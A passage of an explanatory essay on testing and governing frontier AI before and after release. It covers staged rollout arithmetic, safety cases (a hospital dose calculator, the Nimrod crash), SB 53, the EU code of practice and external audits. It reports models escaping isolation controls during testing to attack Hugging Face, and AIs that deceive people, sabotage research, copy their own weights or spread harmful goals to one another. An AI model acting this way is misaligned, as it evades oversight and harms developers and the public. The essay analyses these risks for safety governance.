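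By cancelling the release, OpenAI responded better than Boeing, which had a test pilot's ten-second result for years and did not change the design. The case also shows that tests on a tight schedule can find a serious fault before release. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so cancelling an improved version probably cost it less than cancelling the original would have.

Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would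 not depend on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might not fix the underlying problem.

Commercial pressure on these decisions was considerable. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Not all of OpenAI's rivals paused when it did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. The article describes both companies as slowing some work while "neither is stopping".

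The four cases show that companies can resist the pressure to release, at least for weeks or months, but in each case the company already had a specific result or incident to point to. That is partly how testing should work, since a company has no reason to hold back a model it has good grounds to think safe. But a company that stops after a bad result may still have spent too little time looking for one. The cases are also a biased sample. If a company released a model after a week of good results and missed a fault that another month of testing would have revealed, the release would look like any other. Better evidence would be a company that repeatedly delayed models with good results because it had not finished its planned tests.

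### What the law requires before release

Anthropic says governments are moving to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice as examples. TensorFeed reports that SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

These rules leave much of the content to the developer. For example, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU code. In it, the company commits to running a set of automated evaluations before deployment, considering other evidence such as expert testing, and not deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI also decides what counts as acceptable. It thinks that some risks, such as the use of models to manipulate public opinion, are often easier to deal with by monitoring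 after release than by testing before it.

The EU code is more specific, and accompanies the EU's AI Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. The code is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies with the Act in other ways, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The law firm BCLP says a company that signs the code must report the model's risks, and what it has done about them, to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

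Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess the model, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with few safety restrictions. That would be far more than a shared connection with a usage limit. A signatory does not need outside evaluators if the model has already been proven about as safe as an earlier one, or if the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

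The European Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers make the EU's rules harder to ignore than a company's own promises.

None of the three sets a binding minimum number of days or trials. A minimum number of days would be easy to check and would protect testers from the shortest schedules, but a company could meet it by repeating weak tests. A minimum depth of testing would be more useful but much harder to write, because experts do not agree on how to tell when a tester has found everything a model can do.

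Rules tied to the release date may also take effect too late. OpenAI's governance framework covers models that the company has released, but it covers models used only internally just "in some cases". The EU code goes further in principle, since its *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) commits signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's life. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them, when no rule about the days before a launch would have applied.

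## Staged release, monitoring and safety cases

No test before launch covers everything an open system will encounter, so a careful developer also plans for the faults it has missed. The developer can release the system to a few people first and keep the ability to undo the release. It can also write out its reasons for thinking the system is safe, so that other people can look for the weak ones.

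### Releasing to a few people first

A staged release can start with a small group of the developer's own testers, as Fortune (2025) notes. The imaginary hospital could introduce its dose calculator like this:

1. It chooses one ward to go first. The ward should resemble the rest of the hospital, because a ward without amputees cannot show what happens to amputees.
2. It decides what to watch, such as patients' blood counts and the gap between the program's dose and one based on a direct measurement of kidney function.
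3. It writes a stopping rule, for example that the ward will stop using the program if any dose is more than 20% too high.
4. If an agreed number of patients pass through the ward without breaking the rule, the hospital adds more wards.
5. If a dose does break the rule, the ward returns to its old method the same day, which is possible only if the pharmacists still know how to use it.

The hospital should write the rule for stopping before the first dose. Stopping will be harder later, because people who have spent a year on a program can find an innocent explanation for almost any single bad result.

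A small first group will miss most rare faults. If a fault harms one user in 10,000, the chance that it harms at least one of n randomly chosen users is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

This is 9.5% for 1,000 users, 63% for 10,000 and 99.995% for 100,000.

Staging still prevents a lot of harm. Suppose a company widens access from 1,000 users to 10,000, then 100,000, then a million, and stops after any stage in which it learns of a case. If it learns of every case, the average number of people harmed is

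0.1 + (0.9 × 0.905) + (9 × 0.368) + (90 × 0.00005) ≈ 4.

Each term is the number of people the fault would harm in that stage, multiplied by the chance that the company has not already stopped. Releasing to everyone at once would harm 100 people. But most of the benefit disappears if the company seldom finds out:

| Share of cases the company learns about | People harmed, on average |
|---|---|
| All | 4 |
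| One in 10 | 42 |
| One in 100 | 91 |
| None | 100 |

CrowdStrike would have learned of its faulty file almost immediately, because the computers crashed. Other harms are hard to connect with their cause. If the hospital's calculator sets a dose too low, the cancer may come back, and the doctors will probably attribute this to the disease rather than the dose. Harm can also take time to appear. Carboplatin reduces platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding, most severely about three weeks after a dose. A hospital that extended the calculator to another ward every fortnight would start treating new patients before it saw the worst effects on the previous ones.

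A fault may also make a common problem only slightly more common. If 1% of users complain about the old version and 1.2% about the new one, 1,000 users will produce about 12 complaints instead of 10, which could easily be chance. Even with 7,000 users, the increase would pass the usual 95% threshold only about half the time. The company could watch more measures, but if it watched 20 independent ones, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and stopped at any alarm, it would stop a good release 64% of the time.

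The arithmetic also treats each user's risk as separate. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how an AI might adopt a harmful goal only in rare situations, such as when given a very ambitious task, and how that goal might then spread through the channels AIs use to communicate. As an example of a trait that spread during deployment, it cites the chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on X. A small trial may never produce the first case, and in a large trial the goal could spread widely before anyone reviews the figures.

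### When it is reasonable to learn from use

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in April 2023 for giving AI "early and frequent contact with reality" so that prediction errors are noticed (quoted in Willison, 2023). He also suggested releasing successive versions from a single training run, so that each is only a little better than the last. Smaller steps would help with a weakness of OpenAI's later forecasting method, which is that conversations with an old model contain few requests for things it could not do.

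When a system is released, some people encounter its faults before anyone has fixed them. That is defensible if the harm is limited and the developer will detect it soon and can reverse it. Withdrawing the system does not reverse all the harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but it could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

Whether a system meets these conditions depends partly on the arrangements around it. If a pharmacist compares every dose from the program with one based on measured kidney function, she will see 625 mg next to 425 mg and stop the injection. Without this check, the same program could do permanent damage before anybody noticed.

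A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them. Anyone can copy them, train the safeguards out of them and run the modified model on a private machine, where the developer can't monitor it or install a fix. Outside researchers can study such a model freely and may find faults the developer missed, but no one can make every user stop running the faulty version.

A developer can offer a model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights, which makes this an ordinary staged release except that the last step is irreversible. Open-weight models are also usually some months behind the best closed ones, so people already have some experience with models of similar ability. But most of that experience comes from models with their safeguards in place. Learning from use is a poor justification for publishing a model's weights unless the developer already has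 good evidence that the model could not do severe harm even without safeguards.

### Harm before any release

Marius Hobbhahn objects to testing just before release because a misaligned model could do harm earlier, and the same objection applies to staged release. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) describes models that knowingly deceive people to pursue their own goals as a new kind of insider threat. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists things such a model might do inside a company, including sabotaging AI research and copying its own weights to outside computers.

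According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models in the Hugging Face attack got past the controls meant to isolate them while the company was running them with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version could not have caught this. Other AI companies have since disclosed worrying incidents, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) agrees that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

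Internal use of a model can fail every condition for learning from use, because the harm may reach other companies, a deceptive model will try to hide it, and deleting the model will not help if it has already tampered with its successor's training. Hobbhahn is therefore right that the weeks before a launch are too late to begin, but developers can start the stages of release earlier.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, follows roughly this order. Safeguards are meant to contain the model during research, and to test its alignment and watch its behaviour closely when staff begin to use it. After release, they must protect against misuse and misalignment on a much larger scale. The company also describes how it responds to incidents and discloses them.

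annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a compulsory wait before a company may use a new model internally for anything except safety testing. It would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The company would first give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, so that it could not test one version and use another. But the rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during the sort of test that it allows.

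Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that a company not use a model to build its successor until outsiders have used it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that if a company's safeguards are too weak for public release, they are also too weak for the more dangerous job of building the next model. This is a good argument when the company doubts the model's intentions. It is weaker when the company is worried about its users, because some of them may try thousands of prompts to get help with a weapon, and its own researchers presumably won't. Ninety days of public use would also reveal little about a model that misbehaves only when asked to build its successor.

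### A safety case for the dose calculator

By the definition that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a safety case has to withstand challenge, and it covers only one setting. The hospital's might look like this, with invented figures:

- **Main claim:** The calculator is safe enough to set carboplatin doses for adults at this hospital.
  - **Claim A:** The program gives the dose that its specification requires.
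    - Evidence: it made no errors in 5,000 automatically checked cases.
    - Assumption: staff enter weights in kilograms.
  - **Claim B:** The specified dose suits the patient.
    - Evidence: it was dangerously high for only 1 of 300 patients whose kidney function doctors had measured directly.
    - Assumption: blood creatinine reflects how well the kidneys work.
  - **Claim C:** A pharmacist will catch a dangerous dose before the patient receives it.
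    - Evidence: pharmacists caught 18 of 20 wrong doses that testers had planted.
    - Assumption: the pharmacists will still be checking carefully next year.

If the specified dose is dangerous for 1 patient in 300 and pharmacists catch 90% of dangerous doses, about 1 patient in 3,000 will still receive one. But the study had only 300 patients, so the rate before the pharmacists' check could be as high as 1 in 63, in which case about 1 patient in 630 would receive one. The hospital has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and writing out the argument makes the decision harder to avoid.

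The tree also makes the argument easier to criticize. A kidney specialist who reads the assumption under Claim B will probably think of amputees, and the hospital can then add a rule for them. When the laboratories change how they measure creatinine, the same line shows which part of the argument to recheck. AISI suggests retesting an AI model on similar occasions, such as when a developer connects it to new tools or outside research lets users get more out of it.

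Before gathering evidence, the hospital has to decide what counts as part of the system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers who draw this boundary too tightly will never address some of the risks they are responsible for. A hospital that left its pharmacists out of the system would have no reason to ask whether they were overworked. Long adds that safety engineers usually make claims for stated conditions and intended use, and doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply these methods to highly capable AI. A public chatbot is a hard case even without that difficulty, since some users will try to make it misbehave.

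### How the Nimrod's safety case failed

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Over the previous few years, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence.

The Nimrod Review (2009), the official investigation led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had probably met a very hot pipe, and that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. BAE had rated the relevant fire hazard as improbable. It had also left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to the Ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without proper scrutiny.

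Haddon-Cave found that most of the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after some 30 years of successful flying. That record was evidence of safety, but part of it predated the addition of air-to-air refuelling, which was not in the original design. He recommended making safety cases shorter and calling them "risk cases", to keep people's attention on what could go wrong.

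### Safety cases for training AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to assess compliance with future rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

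Some of OpenAI's guidelines address the Nimrod's problems. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that someone from another team looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent report. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. This gives at least one person the job of doubting the conclusion, though everyone with a veto still works for OpenAI.

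Under the guidelines, training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority safety alert within a set time. This is better than relying on a busy manager to decide to stop, but it means that an unanswered false alarm also halts training. Suppose that one run in 100,000 involves serious misbehaviour, and that a monitor catches 99% of these but also wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. In a million runs, it will flag about 10 bad ones and 1,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alerts will be false. People may then start to dismiss alerts, as programmers do with flaky tests. Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated in August at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored.

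Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* against using safety cases to decide whether AI development may continue. In Westover's view, nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Westover would rather slow AI development now, while researchers work out how to assess the risks.

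The Ministry of Defence accepted a bad safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, even though engineers understand fuel tanks and pipes far better than they understand a frontier model. But BAE's own documents listed the hazards it had not finished analysing, and a careful reader could have found them. Safety cases for AI can likewise show reviewers what a company has not established. At present they are much less reliable as a basis for approving deployment.

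### What outside auditors would need to see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors verify AI companies' safety and security claims, and compare the companies' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, because a company with a well-behaved model can still have poor security.

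The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the audit can support | How feasible it is |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly claims about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader assessment of the company, with more private information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
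| AAL-3 | Conclusions that take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Conclusions that rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, auditors would need to see the model's internals, how the company trained it and divides its computing power, and records of how managers made decisions. They would also interview staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Apollo Research similarly suggests that an outside reviewer could examine sensitive details and publish only the conclusion.

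Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days, because companies keep changing their models and people keep changing how they use them. Auditors should therefore list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding should lapse when those conditions no longer hold. An audit marked as valid until the model gets internet access would be more useful than one marked only with a date.

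Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have some interest in creating demand for audits. A larger problem is that a company paying for its own audit may look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, making people wait before they move between AI companies and auditors, finding other ways to pay for audits, and setting up a body to audit the auditors. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but many questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

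Auditors' access is still a problem even when a company agrees to work with them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on December 4, 2026, that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed a four-month trial. The limits might prevent Apollo from learning whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Until they have it, an audit may find no problem only because the auditors could not look in the right place.

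### How aviation uses evidence about process

Regulators do not certify an airliner's software on test results alone, since showing by testing that it fails no more than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours. Most developers follow DO-178C, a standard that the FAA accepts. It sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and someone other than the author must check 30 of them. Developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, and keep records that an inspector can examine. The standard doesn't require them to calculate a failure rate.

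These records show how people worked, and inspectors infer from them that few serious faults remain. For airliners the inference is reasonable, because engineers developed the software for many earlier aircraft in a similar way and those aircraft have excellent safety records. Frontier models have no comparable history, and a developer can't link a requirement to particular weights in a model. But an auditor could still learn from process records whether the testers had enough time, who answered the alerts, and what happened to the dissent report.

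Even in aviation, careful records cannot make up for a false assumption. Boeing could have traced every line of the MCAS code to a requirement and still been wrong about how quickly pilots would respond.
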